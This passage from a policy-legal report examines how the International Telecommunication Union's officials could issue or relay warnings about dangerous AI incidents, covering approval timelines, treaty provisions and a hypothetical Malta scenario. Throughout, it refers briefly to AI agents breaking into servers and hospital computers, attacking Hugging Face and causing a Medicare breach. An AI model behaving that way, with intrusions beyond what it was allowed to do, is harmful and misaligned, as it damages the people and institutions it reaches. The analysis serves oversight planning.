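These dates depend on meetings falling at exactly the right time. Study Group 17's approvals suggest that its main meetings are six to eight months apart. If it met in June and December 2027, a proposal made in January would wait five months before the group could act on it, unless a working party met sooner. The table shows the earliest approval in each case, assuming nobody objects.

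| Circumstances | Alternative process | Traditional process |
|---|---|---|
| Finished draft, meetings in late January and early May 2027 | Early March 2027 | Early May 2027 |
| Finished draft, meetings in June and December 2027 | Mid-July 2027 | December 2027 |
| Draft needs six months' work after the June meeting | January 2028 | About June 2028 |

The last row is the most plausible. Members would have to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, and six months is a short time to do that. If one government then used its objections to move the draft from the quicker route to the slower one, approval could slip to late 2028, when the next assembly is due.

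### The other two Sectors

The radiocommunication and development study groups follow their own rules, and neither is an obvious place for this work. Radiocommunication groups can ask governments to adopt and approve a text in a single consultation by letter, which usually lasts two months, so they don't always need a further meeting. If one government objects, the text goes back to the group. The radiocommunication groups might help with broadcasting an alert by radio or satellite, but not with judging how serious an AI incident is.

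Development study groups mainly produce reports and guidelines over a four-year cycle, so they would be slow to create an alert format. Once the format existed, they could usefully advise governments on how to set up an office to receive AI alerts.

### Ways to shorten the work

Members could save drafting time by adapting the Common Alerting Protocol, an existing message format for disaster warnings. They could also split the work, sending the message format through the alternative process while governments debated the severity scale and contact procedure. The format might then be ready months earlier, but warnings could still go to the wrong people until governments agreed on the contact procedure.

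A study group can also publish guidance that is not a Recommendation. Resolution 1 calls such texts "non-normative documents", and the group only has to agree them, without going through either approval process. Since Recommendations are voluntary, companies might be just as willing to follow guidance. Guidance would carry less authority with governments, but it would let people try out a severity scale before fixing it in a standard.

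That trial could be valuable because the ITU discourages frequent changes to its standards. Under both processes, members should normally wait at least two years before seeking approval to amend a new standard, unless they are adding to it or correcting a serious error or omission. AI systems can change a great deal in that time, so a severity scale written around agents that break into servers might fit the next kind of incident badly.

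Companies and governments can use a draft standard while they wait for approval. Two governments could agree to exchange warnings in a format that no study group had approved, and an ITU official with authority to send an alert could send it by ordinary email. An approved standard would make the warning easier to understand and harder to overlook, but it would not give the official that authority.

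## What may the Secretary-General and the Bureau directors decide alone?

None of the treaty articles on the ITU's officials authorises them to warn the world about a dangerous AI system. But the Secretary-General may publish information, and in an emergency she may overrule her four elected colleagues. Together, these powers give her a reasonable case for relaying someone else's warning. Her case for issuing an alert on the ITU's own judgement is weaker, and a Bureau director acting alone would have less to rely on. All of this assumes that a misbehaving AI agent counts as a telecommunication matter.

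### The Secretary-General's powers

Under the ITU Constitution, the Secretary-General directs the General Secretariat, coordinates the ITU's activities and makes sure it uses its resources economically. She answers to the Council for administration and finance. She is also the ITU's legal representative, roughly meaning that she signs agreements and acts in legal disputes on its behalf. That role lets her commit the ITU to decisions within its powers, but it doesn't add to those powers.

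Most of the Secretary-General's functions under Article 5 of the ITU Convention concern budgets, staff and conferences. She also reports to the Council on changes in the telecommunication environment and recommends responses, so she can warn governments about AI agents in general terms. But she prepares that report with the other elected officials, and the Council normally meets once a year.

No. 98 is the most useful provision for anyone who wants to send a warning. It requires the Secretary-General to do what is necessary for the "timely publication and distribution" of several kinds of document, including information bulletins and documents "communicated to the Union". Suppose a government emails the ITU a report that an AI agent has broken into its servers. That report is a document communicated to the ITU, so the Secretary-General could argue that No. 98 covers publishing it. She would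 not need a request from the Council or a conference. An information bulletin wouldn't have to be on the Council's list of ITU publications, which covers only service documents (reference works for telecommunication operators) and documents that a conference has asked for.

A government that disliked the warning could reply that No. 98 is about printing and mailing. The provision appears among others on conference secretariats and the ITU's journal, and reading it as a duty to publish every letter the ITU receives would make little sense. It also gives no guidance on who may write a bulletin about a new subject. This objection is fairly strong against an alert, which staff would have to write themselves, and weaker against relaying a government's own report.

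Under No. 99, the Secretary-General publishes a journal about telecommunication. She may collect the information herself or obtain it from other international organisations, so she doesn't have to wait for governments to send it. But the journal is a periodical, which makes it poorly suited to urgent warnings.

No. 104 also requires her to perform any other functions the Council entrusts to her. The Council could therefore make alerts part of her job without amending a treaty, as long as the treaties allow the ITU to send them at all. Until it does, she would have to rely on her own reading of the existing text. No. 91 helps her a little by making her responsible for legal advice to the ITU. In an emergency, lawyers in her own secretariat would give the first opinion on whether she could publish. Governments could later reject that opinion, but the warning would already be public.

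### The Bureau directors' powers

The table shows the Convention provisions that come closest to letting an official warn people, with the Secretary-General's included for comparison.

| Power | Who holds it | Must somebody ask first? | Possible use for an AI warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish information bulletins and documents sent to the ITU (No. 98) | Secretary-General | No | Relaying a report from a government or another body |
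| Publish a journal about telecommunication (No. 99) | Secretary-General | No | Background information only |
| Exchange data with members (Nos. 178, 203 and 220) | All three directors | No | Circulating technical details, but only to members |
| Publish findings under the rules on radio frequencies (No. 171) | Radiocommunication director | No | None, unless the incident involves frequencies |
| Help resolve harmful radio interference (No. 173) | Radiocommunication director | Yes, an affected government | Only if an AI system disrupts radio signals |
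| Prepare technical information for developing countries (No. 221) | Development director | No | Advice on protecting networks |
| Advise countries on their telecommunication problems (No. 225) | Development director, with the others | Yes, the country concerned | Help after an attack |

The radiocommunication director comes closest to having the authority that an alert requires. He applies detailed rules on the use of frequencies and publishes his findings, even if a government dislikes them. But the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of elected experts, approves those rules beforehand, after governments have had a chance to comment. Nobody has written equivalent rules for judging the behaviour of an AI agent. Even in his own field, the director needs a country's agreement to change or delete an entry in the ITU's frequency register that no longer matches how that country uses the frequency.

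The power to exchange data looks more promising for a director who wants to warn members quickly. The Convention allows exchange in "machine-readable and other forms", which would cover an email or a list of the internet addresses from which an agent was working. The information would go to governments and to the companies and other bodies that have joined a Sector, which might suit a government that wanted to help others without publicity. To publish the data, the director would have to make arrangements with the Secretary-General, including for publication in the ITU's official languages, and translation could delay it.

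However, the same provisions deal with keeping the Sectors' documents and databases up to date. They were almost certainly not written to cover accusations against a company. A director could more easily defend sending out internet addresses than announcing that a named developer had lost control of its system.

The development director's power under No. 221 would be useful once the immediate danger had passed. Nele Leosk could then publish advice on how to search a network for signs of an intruding agent. She would have to prepare it with the General Secretariat and the other Sectors, and its purpose would have to be to help developing countries improve their telecommunication networks.

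### Five elected officials

Governments elect all five of the ITU's top officials, and no two of them may have the same nationality. This makes the Secretary-General less powerful than her title suggests. The Constitution says that the Deputy Secretary-General is responsible to her and that she is responsible to the Council for administration and finance, but it has no matching sentence making the directors responsible to her. The articles on elections and the General Secretariat give her no power to dismiss them. If a director's post becomes vacant, she arranges for somebody to cover it until the Council appoints a successor.

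The Secretary-General has influence over the Bureau directors' staff and money. Directors choose their Bureau's staff, but the Secretary-General appoints them and has the final say on dismissals. Staff work under the "direct orders" of their director but remain under the Secretary-General's administrative control.

The Secretary-General might want to send an alert on a Saturday, and the staff who know most about network security might work for Seizo Onoe, the standardization director. If he thinks the evidence is too thin, he can tell them not to take part. No. 93 lets her reassign them temporarily to cope with changing workloads. She must consult him but doesn't need his agreement. She still can't make him endorse the alert, and arguing over who gives them orders would waste hours she may not have.

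The Joint Inspection Unit, a team of independent inspectors who review management across the UN system, has criticised this arrangement. In *Comments on the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) Report*, Utsumi (2001) explained that he had requested the first review, as Secretary-General, to contribute to the ITU's reforms. In *Review of Management and Administration in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*, the inspectors Duque González and Othman (2001) found that no other UN organisation elected its top five officials. They thought the treaties were intended to give the Secretary-General final responsibility for the secretariat's decisions, but that unclear wording obscured this. The rules for the Coordination Committee seemed to prevent the Secretary-General from being fully in charge. Yet the Bureaux weren't independent either, because they did not fully control their own budgets.

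According to Duque González and Othman, this contradiction was central to a "managerial inertia" at the top of the ITU, which seemed to affect every level below. They also found that when the Secretary-General delegated authority, this often meant only permission to sign documents. The inspectors were writing about routine management, but the same problem could easily arise with an AI alert. If five officials have a claim to be involved and none is clearly responsible, each has a reason to wait for the others.

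They recommended that governments elect only the Secretary-General, who would appoint the deputy and the directors after consulting governments. A larger management committee would replace the Coordination Committee and include deputy directors and the heads of planning, finance and personnel.

Tarasov and Achamkulangare (2016) used milder language in a second review 15 years later, *Review of Management and Administration in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*. They wrote that having elected officials head the three Bureaux might create risks for coherence, accountability and reporting lines. Their 12 formal recommendations included a review of the ITU's management committees and a single accountability framework, but not an end to electing directors.

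Both reviews concerned management and administration, so they are only indirect evidence of how the officials would handle an emergency. ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) describes an ITU reservation from 1982 that denies the inspectors the power to investigate telecommunication matters. One councillor suggested in 2026 that the Plenipotentiary Conference consider withdrawing the reservation.

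### Attempts to change the structure

Governments began their own review in 2002, when the Plenipotentiary Conference's Resolution 108 called for a working group on the Coordination Committee and the roles of the elected officials. According to ITU's *Functioning of the Coordination Committee and role of Elected Officials* (2007), the Council agreed in 2003 to create the group, the group first met in June 2004, and a report went to the Council in 2005. The group met in person only once and did the rest of its work electronically.

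The ITU compiled several competing proposals for the next conference, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in 2006. European governments wanted the directors to be appointed instead of elected. They argued that having so many elected officials complicated management and that most UN agencies elected only their head and sometimes a deputy. They also proposed deleting both treaty articles on the Coordination Committee, which would have removed the urgent-decision clause. The Secretary-General would have had little need for the clause, because there would no longer have been a committee of elected equals to overrule.

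The United States proposed the opposite, making each elected director responsible to the Council for their Bureau's work. That would have protected directors even more from the Secretary-General. The Arab states and the RCC, the regional group that includes Russia, wanted to keep the existing structure. African governments supported continued elections and suggested involving the Council's chair or vice-chair in the Coordination Committee where appropriate. Asia-Pacific governments asked for an expert group to study the matter.

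The European plan failed. The treaties still provide for five elected officials and a Coordination Committee, although since 2006 the Committee has had to make a report of its proceedings available to all Member States. *Functioning of the Coordination Committee*, a later paper from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation, argued that the Committee worked well and that the treaties needed no change. The Sectors were partly independent, so somebody had to coordinate them. APT's *Accountability of the elected officials* noted that governments had discussed accountability at several conferences without agreeing.

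A single person in charge could act faster in an emergency. But the 2006 Asia-Pacific proposal recorded the opinion that electing everyone together let governments choose a balanced team, and governments may trust a warning more if officials from five countries have agreed to it. The structure may also have lasted because each post gives governments a chance to have one of their nationals in the leadership.

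### The urgent-decision clause

Under No. 109 of the ITU Convention, the five officials on the Committee must try to reach conclusions unanimously. If a majority does not support a decision, the chair may still make it alone in "exceptional circumstances", after judging that the matter is urgent and cannot wait for the Council's next session.

The chair is the Secretary-General or, in her absence, the Deputy Secretary-General. A Bureau director can't use the clause, even if the incident concerns that director's own Sector. The Convention lets the Secretary-General delegate the management of resources but doesn't mention delegating this power. A duty officer could wake her at night with a draft alert, but probably couldn't approve it for her.

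The clause applies "in the absence of the support of the majority". A majority of the five-member Committee is three, so the Secretary-General needs the clause only when fewer than two colleagues support her. She might argue that she also lacks majority support when she can't reach the others in time, but the clause provides for her to pass on their written views, which suggests that she should at least try to consult them.

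The Coordination Committee can meet quickly. The Convention requires it to meet at least once a month and allows any two members to request another meeting, with no minimum notice. In practice, ITU's *Coordination Committee* page lists no meeting between 8 February and 18 May 2022, but the Committee met on 11, 12 and 25 September 2025. Its five members can also confer by telephone within an hour.

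The Convention does not define "exceptional circumstances". An AI agent breaking into hospitals in several countries would surely qualify, but the Medicare breach might not. The test of urgency is easier to meet, because the clause lets the chair judge what is urgent and the Council rarely meets. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Council's annual session had ended about two months earlier, and a warning delayed until the next one would have come too late to be useful.

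The chair acts "on the Chairman's own responsibility". This probably means that she answers politically for the decision and can't blame the Committee. It is less likely to mean that a company could sue her personally over a false alarm, because governments grant the ITU's elected officials privileges and immunities connected with their work. These are subject to each country's laws, so her protection may vary by country.

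Afterwards she must report "promptly in writing" to the Council's member governments, giving her reasons and any written views from the other officials. There is no fixed deadline. She could meet this duty by sending governments the alert and her explanation when she published it. The Council might criticise her or instruct her not to do it again, but it would have difficulty undoing a warning people had already read.

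Even if every condition is met, the chair "may" decide but doesn't have to. A Secretary-General who saw strong evidence on a Friday evening and waited until Monday would not have broken this rule.

### Whether the clause covers a public warning

The best argument that an alert is a matter for the Committee comes from No. 149 of the Constitution, under which the Committee advises on "external relations and public information" as well as on administration. A public warning about an AI agent is public information, and sending it to governments is external relations. No. 149 excludes some subjects that belong to only one Sector, but the exclusion seems to cover administrative and technical cooperation matters, not public information. A director would therefore find it hard to keep an alert from the Committee by claiming that network security belonged to his Sector.

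Under the clause, the chair is also plainly meant to decide some matters that would otherwise go to the Council. She has to submit matters that are important but not urgent to the next session. A supporter of alerts could say that the clause exists for decisions that would be worthless if they had to wait for governments.

However, No. 149 describes the Committee as an "internal management team" that advises and assists the Secretary-General. Such a team might decide how to answer journalists or whether to announce a new standard. "Public information" could mean only information about the ITU's own work, and warning the world that a particular company's AI system is dangerous would go well beyond that. The Committee must also take the treaties and the Council's decisions into account, so it can't use an emergency as a reason to ignore them.

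The clause is also hard to read as a source of new power because the Secretary-General, as chair, can use it only when most of the Committee doesn't support her. If it created a power to issue alerts, she would have that power when her colleagues disagreed with her but not when they agreed, which nobody is likely to have intended. It makes more sense to read the clause as a way to break a deadlock over something that ITU officials may already do.

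On that reading, if the Secretary-General may relay a government's warning under No. 98, the clause lets her do so when time is short, even if three colleagues are reluctant. It doesn't let her issue an alert in the ITU's name if she otherwise lacks that power, however urgent the danger. A cautious Secretary-General could stay closer to relaying a warning by publishing only facts that a government or the affected company had confirmed, and naming that government or company as the source.

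It is unclear whether any Secretary-General has ever used the clause. Using it should have produced a written report to the Council and probably left some trace in the Committee's records. The ITU lists those records by number and date from October 2002 to October 2025, but the list doesn't show what the officials discussed. A public warning sent over the objections of most of the Committee would presumably have attracted attention, and there is no known example. Without a precedent, both sides in a dispute could claim that the wording supported them.

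### Protection from governments and companies

The Constitution's ban on outside instructions, in No. 150, covers any "authority outside the Union", not just governments, so an AI company couldn't order the ITU to keep quiet about an incident. Under No. 151, Member States and Sector Members (the companies and other organisations that have joined a Sector) must also not try to influence officials in their work. A developer that belonged to the ITU would break this rule by pressing staff to withdraw an accurate warning. It could still correct a mistake, and staff should want to hear from it before publishing.

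These rules protect officials only "in the performance of their duties", and only from pressure from outside the ITU. They would not shield the Secretary-General from a Council instruction to stop issuing alerts, because the Council is the ITU's own governing body. A government that opposed alerts would therefore have a better chance of stopping them by gathering support in the Council than by pressing the Secretary-General directly.

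Elected officials also have fairly weak protection against their home governments. A government should avoid recalling one of its nationals from an elected post before the next Plenipotentiary Conference, but only "as far as possible". The Secretary-General is American. The US government could not lawfully tell her what to publish, but people might suspect her of going easy on an American company such as OpenAI, or of being too hard on a Chinese one.

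The ITU addresses this problem for the Radio Regulations Board, whose members must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. The Constitution's article on the five elected officials has no such rule, although it forbids conduct incompatible with their status as international officials. If the Secretary-General stepped aside voluntarily, the Deputy Secretary-General could chair the Committee, but it is unclear from the text whether stepping aside would count as her "absence".

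### Re-election

An elected official may serve only two terms in the same post. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won her second term in Doha, so she cannot run for Secretary-General again. If she issued an alert that annoyed a powerful government, that government couldn't punish her by voting against her in 2030. The same is true of Onoe at the Standardization Bureau.

The other three, Adel Darwish, Eric Fournier and Leosk, have more to lose because they won their current posts for the first time in Doha and may seek a second term. The limit also applies to each post separately, so any of the five could still run for a different one. In 2006 European governments proposed closing this route for anyone who had served two terms, according to the ITU, but the rule the conference adopted limits only re-election to "the same post". An ambitious director might therefore hesitate to support a warning about a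 company from a country with many allies.

Officials probably think about more than votes. Failing to warn people could also damage a candidate, especially with governments whose systems were attacked. But everybody would see a false alarm, whereas a warning that staff never sent might remain unknown for years.

### Money and staff

The Secretary-General manages the ITU's resources, but the Council approves the budget every two years and the operational plans every year, and also decides on plans for posts. The Secretary-General could handle a single emergency with existing staff, but a permanent alert desk would soon appear in documents that need the Council's approval, which would give governments a chance to object.

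Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or a little more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. They would also need lawyers, translators and technical experts to call on. An on-call rota would cost less, but someone would still have to be available at night and on weekends.

The ITU has little spare money for this. It had to cut 6 million Swiss francs from its 2026–2027 budget to match its expected income, according to its report on the Council's discussions in May 2026. Staff had found half of that by cutting travel and special service agreements, a type of short-term contract, but still had to find the other 3 million. Some councillors wanted the ITU to reduce these contracts further and use them only where no existing staff could do the work. That would make it harder to hire outside AI experts quickly, although an alert desk might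 well be able to show that the ITU had nobody suitable.

ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (March 2026) noted that ITU had asked the Council for more money for its AI activities. There were already more than 100 of these, and over 40 staff helped to plan sessions for AI for Good. But organising talks about useful applications of AI is very different from investigating an attack. The report also presented ITU's AI work as based on mandates that governments had adopted. If the Secretary-General spent the extra money on alerts without such a mandate, she could expect difficult questions from the Council.

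The Council document containing the request also proposed moving a surplus of 559,800 francs into a fund for development projects. If the AI money was also a one-off, it might pay to set up an alert desk but not to run it every year.

A government could offer to pay instead. The 2006 proposals quote a provision of the Convention that lets the Secretary-General accept voluntary contributions in cash or in kind, if any conditions attached are consistent with the ITU's purposes and programmes. A country could lend experts or fund a trial, which might get a desk running before the next budget. Other governments might then suspect that the donor influenced which incidents the desk reported, and money from an AI company would raise more suspicion still.

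## Which urgent notices do ITU staff already pass on?

ITU staff already have a duty to relay one kind of urgent notice. When a government suspends international telecommunication service, the Secretary-General must immediately tell every other Member State. She needs nobody's approval and doesn't judge whether the suspension was justified. A government that discovered a dangerous AI system could similarly ask ITU staff to pass on a warning, but they would have no clear duty to agree unless that government had also suspended a service. Once sent, the warning might go unread in a telecommunication ministry's inbox all weekend.

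### Suspensions of service

Article 35 of the ITU Constitution allows a Member State to suspend international service if it immediately notifies all the others "through the Secretary-General". The state can suspend all service or only part of it, such as calls to one country or incoming data.

ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (2013), a binding treaty, set out the next step. Article 9.1 of the current version, adopted in Dubai in 2012, requires the government to notify the Secretary-General of the suspension and, later, of the return to normal. Under Article 9.2, she must "immediately bring such information to the attention of all other Member States". The 1988 version, printed in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Administrative Telegraph and Telephone Conference* (1989), imposes the same duties in Articles 7.1 and 7.2, in almost the same words.

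Governments disagree about whether having two versions of the ITRs causes problems, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). But both versions require the Secretary-General to forward a suspension notice at once.

This gives her a much stronger basis for acting than her general powers to publish information. She doesn't have to argue that the notice falls within her job or get the other elected officials to agree, since they can't overrule a treaty duty by vote. She may use the most appropriate means of communication, which today would include email and telephone. Governments must also be told when the suspension ends. An AI alert would need a similar follow-up, because a company that disconnected a service would want to know when it could safely reconnect it.

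Article 35 has no exception for national security, so a government can't keep a suspension secret from its rivals, and the Secretary-General must notify every member state. Under Article 34, a government that stops a private telegram must normally notify the office that sent it, but not if the notice might endanger the state. The lack of a similar exception in Article 35 could be awkward for an AI warning, because a government might want to tell its allies that an agent had found a weakness in its hospital computers without telling everybody who might exploit it.

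### How often governments use the procedure

The ITU doesn't appear to publish a count of the suspension notices governments send, or any record of how quickly it forwards them. In *Items for the Final Report Annex*, Hill (2024) reviewed the Regulations line by line for the ITU's expert group, in a table with a column for data on their use, but left that column empty for Article 9.

Hill suggested that governments could drop Article 9 because it overlaps with Article 35 of the Constitution and with Nos. 98 and 99 of the Convention, the provisions on publishing information. If Hill is right that No. 98 largely overlaps with a duty to forward urgent notices, it is harder to dismiss No. 98 as a rule about printing and mailing. But this is one contributor's reading, and dropping Article 9 would remove the clearest statement that the Secretary-General herself must act immediately.

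Members of the expert group disagreed about whether anyone relies on the Regulations. Some surveyed telecommunication operators in their region and found none that used them, while others found that operators in their region did, including in their commercial agreements. Neither survey is much evidence about suspension notices, which come from governments.

The Operational Bulletin that ITU (2000) published on 15 April includes a notice of a German suspension of service, with a reference dated 7 April. Anyone who relied on the Bulletin would have learned of the suspension eight days after that date, though staff may have told governments sooner by other means. The entry names the company Deutsche Telekom but no German ministry, which suggests that operators sometimes supplied such notices themselves.

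Internet shutdowns would be the best test of the procedure. In a court brief on Kazakhstan, the digital rights group Access Now (2026) describes them as intentional disruptions of the internet or electronic communications and notes that governments can impose them with immediate effect. Many shutdowns presumably also interrupt international traffic, but there is no known count of how many governments notified the ITU.

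People abroad may instead hear about such decisions from their phone company. In February 2026, Telecom Armenia told its subscribers in *Temporary Roaming Suspension in Iran* (2026) that all mobile operators in Iran had suspended roaming on the orders of the Iranian authorities, and that it didn't know when the service would return. Roaming lets travellers use their phones on a foreign network, so this was probably a partial suspension under Article 35. The message doesn't mention the ITU, but a phone company has no reason to tell its customers about treaty procedures, and Iran may well have notified the Secretary-General.

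A government that preferred to stay silent could also claim to be acting under the second part of Article 34, which lets a state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. A government that shut down the internet during protests could easily describe its decision in those terms. Unlike the rule on telegrams, this part doesn't require the state to notify anyone. Neither article sets a penalty for failing to send a notice.

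Failing to report a shutdown does less harm than failing to report an AI incident would, because operators in other countries can see that their traffic has stopped. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, and other governments could have learned about it only if somebody had told them. The ITU might therefore do more good by relaying AI warnings than suspension notices, but it would depend just as heavily on governments deciding to report.

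### The Operational Bulletin and other standing notices

The ITU's Operational Bulletin comes out twice a month and gives telecommunication operators practical information they need, such as new network codes and restrictions on services. Most of this information comes from outside the ITU. Governments also bring complaints about harmful radio interference to the Radiocommunication Bureau. The table shows who has to act first in each case.

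| Subject | Who starts the process | What ITU staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of international service | The government that suspends it | Forward the notice to all other Member States immediately |
| Operational, administrative or statistical information about international services | A government, or an operator with its government's permission | Distribute it on the basis of decisions by the Council or a conference |
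| Changes to a country's telephone service | The country's ministry or regulator | Publish them in the Bulletin |
| Billing contacts for ships' radio calls | Governments | Add them to the ITU's list of ship stations |
| Misuse of international telephone numbers | Governments, which must try to prevent it | Nothing under the Regulations' article on numbers |

The second row comes from Article 10 of the 2012 Regulations and could be useful for AI warnings. The Council could decide that governments' reports of AI agents attacking telecommunication networks count as operational information, and staff could then distribute those reports routinely. Staff can't use the article to start an AI section of the Bulletin on their own, because they must follow decisions of the Council or a conference.

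Both sides of that debate could cite the 2012 text. Under Article 6, governments should work individually and collectively for the security of international networks, which favours sharing news of an attack. But Article 1 excludes "content-related aspects of telecommunications" from the Regulations, and a government could reasonably cite this against warnings about a chatbot's answers. The 1988 version contains neither provision.

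Even with the Council's permission, the Bulletin would be too slow for an attack in progress. The deadline for the 1 July issue was 15 June (ITU, 2026), and the deadline for the 15 May issue was 30 April (ITU, 2026). In 2000 the gap between deadline and publication was only five to seven days. If a government had reported the attack on Hugging Face the day it began, 11 July, the news would probably have appeared on 1 August.

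The Bulletin has carried something like a warning about misconduct. In April 2000 it included a note from the Standardization Bureau on "call-back" and other practices that broke the relevant rules. Call-back avoids high charges by making an international call start in the cheaper country. A more recent issue still has a call-back heading, but it refers to a resolution that the Plenipotentiary Conference revised in 2006. So ITU staff circulate notices about unwelcome uses of the network, at least where governments have already agreed on the subject.

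The ITU keeps a list of ship stations, the radios aboard ships, that links each one to a particular vessel and can help rescuers work out who is in trouble. The list is useful in an emergency because people supplied the details long before. Staff could also keep a similar directory for AI incidents, with a contact at each large developer and in each government who would answer the telephone at night. This would probably be easier to start than an alert service, because collecting telephone numbers does not involve accusing anyone.

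### Priority for safety-of-life messages

Article 40 of the ITU Constitution requires international telecommunication services to give "absolute priority" to messages concerning safety of life at sea, on land, in the air or in outer space, and to exceptionally urgent epidemiological messages from the World Health Organization (WHO).

Article 40 covers how networks carry urgent messages but doesn't authorize anyone to issue them. WHO needs authority from elsewhere to warn about an outbreak, and Article 40 then helps the warning get through. ITU staff would likewise need authority from elsewhere to issue an alert about an AI system.

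A warning that an AI agent was interfering with ambulance dispatch or air traffic control would surely qualify for priority because it would concern safety of life, whether it came from a government, a company or the ITU. Messages about the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach would not have qualified, because neither incident seems to have put lives at risk. The clause on WHO is even narrower. It would cover a WHO message about an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, but only because of the epidemic.

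Article 5 of the Regulations gives safety-of-life messages absolute priority only "where technically practicable". The Constitution has no such limit and prevails if the two conflict, although technical failures can still prevent a message from being sent.

Government messages come next in priority, as far as practicable, if the sender specifically asks. The Regulations define them as messages from heads of state, ministers, military commanders, diplomats and certain senior UN figures, and replies to those messages. The definition doesn't mention the ITU's Secretary-General, so a message from her to the other 193 governments might not get priority unless it concerned safety of life. Her reply to a minister who reported a rogue AI agent would qualify, because the definition covers replies.

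Article 46 of the ITU Constitution requires radio stations to accept distress calls with absolute priority, answer them and immediately take whatever action is required. This duty doesn't apply to ITU officials, so it wouldn't oblige them to respond to a report about an AI agent.

Network priority would rarely save much time. Faster transmission would not have made anyone open OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sooner. Priority would matter if an AI system had overloaded or damaged the networks, because ordinary email might then not arrive.

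### Reaching the right person

The Bulletin of 1 July 2026 gives telephone numbers and general email addresses for the ITU, the Standardization Bureau and the Radiocommunication Bureau. These are suitable for routine notices during working hours, such as a new telephone code. To report an AI incident at night or on a weekend, a government would need to know that somebody was watching the inbox and could reach the Secretary-General. Staff must forward suspension notices immediately, but that duty doesn't ensure that anyone reads a message when it arrives.

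The ITU's usual contacts might also be the wrong people to receive an AI warning. Recent notices in the Bulletin came from bodies such as Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, Guyana's Telecommunications Agency and the Malta Communications Authority. Some of these may have close links with their country's security agencies, but if the ITU wrote only to telecommunication bodies, its warning could be delayed within each country. This happened in Australia, where news of the Medicare breach took days to reach all the agencies that needed it.

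Staff could reasonably send a government's warning at once in its original language and translations later. The Constitution requires the ITU to use Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish for its documents, following decisions of the Plenipotentiary Conference. That would cover an alert in the ITU's own name, but a government's warning is that government's document. Staff already circulate some papers in one language, such as Hill's 2024 paper for the expert group, which is marked "English only". For suspension notices, the word "immediately" would be hard to reconcile with waiting for five translations.

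Translation could still introduce errors. A warning might describe a developer as "suspected" of losing control of its system, and a hurried translator might turn that into a confirmed fact. If versions of an ITU text differ, the French one prevails, but that would do little to help a company whose customers had read the mistake in Spanish. Staff could reduce this risk by marking the government's original as the authoritative text and preparing standard phrases in all six languages beforehand.

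### An example: a warning from Malta

Suppose that on a Friday evening, Malta finds an AI agent breaking into its hospitals' computers. At 9 pm, the Malta Communications Authority emails the ITU. The Authority names the American company that runs the agent, lists the internet addresses the agent is using, and asks the Secretary-General to inform every government.

Malta has not suspended any service, so Article 9 of the Regulations doesn't oblige the Secretary-General to forward its email. She may still distribute it under No. 98 of the Convention, although a government could object. If she adds only a short covering note, she would be doing little more than passing on Malta's message. In the note, she should name Malta as the source, state that the ITU has not checked the claims, and give a Maltese telephone number for questions.

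She should first check that the email is genuine, because somebody could forge a warning to damage a competitor or to make hospitals disconnect their own systems. Governments have long recognised this danger. They agreed in Article 47 of the Constitution to prevent false distress and safety signals, even if they were thinking mainly of radio. Calling a known number at the Maltese authority would take a few minutes and would establish who sent the warning, without staff having to judge whether it was right.

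Staff would find it harder to decide what to do about the company's name. Leaving it in could harm an innocent company, but if they removed it without asking, they would be editing Malta's warning, and other governments wouldn't know whose system to look for. They could ask Malta whether it wanted to send a version without the name, but the decision should be Malta's. Staff have no power to demand the company's records or to order operators to block the agent. They would also go beyond relaying the warning if they added that the ITU considered the company's system dangerous.

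Suppose Malta stops all incoming data traffic from the American network the agent is using. This looks like a partial suspension under Article 35, which requires Malta to notify the other governments immediately through the Secretary-General. She must forward the notice at once to all 193 of them, including the United States, and do the same when Malta reports that it has restored the traffic.

The Secretary-General has to forward the news that Malta has suspended the service. The Regulations don't require Malta to give reasons, so it is less clear whether she must forward any it gives. But if the notice reads "suspended because of an attack by an AI agent", it would be strange for staff to delete the reason. A government could therefore get a warning to every Member State by attaching it to a genuine suspension, and the Secretary-General would have little basis for refusing to forward it.

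This route has limits. Network operators often block a handful of internet addresses, and other governments might not accept that doing so suspends an international service. Cutting off a larger network could harm Maltese hospitals that depend on it, which is a serious risk to take just to oblige the ITU to forward a message. Malta would also have to tell every government, even if it wanted to warn only a few.

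In either case, ITU staff could send the warning from Geneva on Friday night if somebody was on duty. Even if the Secretary-General approved it by 11 pm and staff sent the English original immediately, a telecommunication ministry in Paris that next opened its inbox at 9 am on Monday would read it 60 hours after Malta sent it, and would still have to find the right person in the health ministry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nearly finished by that point. On Friday night, Malta's security agency could telephone the counterparts it already knew, and they would probably act sooner. The ITU could help most with the countries whose phone numbers Malta didn't have, if it had collected those numbers in advance.

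## What has happened when ITU staff acted in a crisis?

ITU staff have publicly warned about dangerous software before, and no government is known to have approved the warning first. In May 2012 an ITU official told a news agency that a spying program called Flame was a serious threat, and two days later the ITU published a statement about it. Staff were much more cautious in 2026, when Gulf governments accused Iran of attacking their networks. Their earliest known action was to pass on a letter, 55 days after the first strikes. There are very few such cases, but they suggest that staff can speak out without a vote, at least when they don't have to accuse a government.

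The table also includes staff's work on the security of the 2026 Doha conference, because governments had agreed beforehand what staff should do.

| | Flame, 2012 | Attacks on Gulf networks, 2026 | Security of the Doha conference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Kaspersky Lab found a spying program in the Middle East | Strikes on data centres and other sites from 28 February | A regional war put the venue in doubt |
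| First known public staff action | 29 May: an official announced a warning | 24 April: the Secretary-General passed on a letter | A security report to the Council |
| Authority | The ITU's cybersecurity programme | A request from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | An arrangement made at the Council's spring session |
| First known government decision | None | 1 May: a Council resolution | The spring arrangement itself |
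| Time from staff action to decision | Not applicable | 7 days | None, because the decision came first |
| Known objection | Outside critics suspected political motives | Iran rejected the accusations | None to the monitoring |

### The Flame warning

Flame spied on selected computers, mostly in Iran. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, announced preliminary findings that it had been in use since March 2010 without any security software detecting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' entry on Flame lists suspected victims in 13 places, including France and Austria, and names Israel and the United States as the suspected sponsors.

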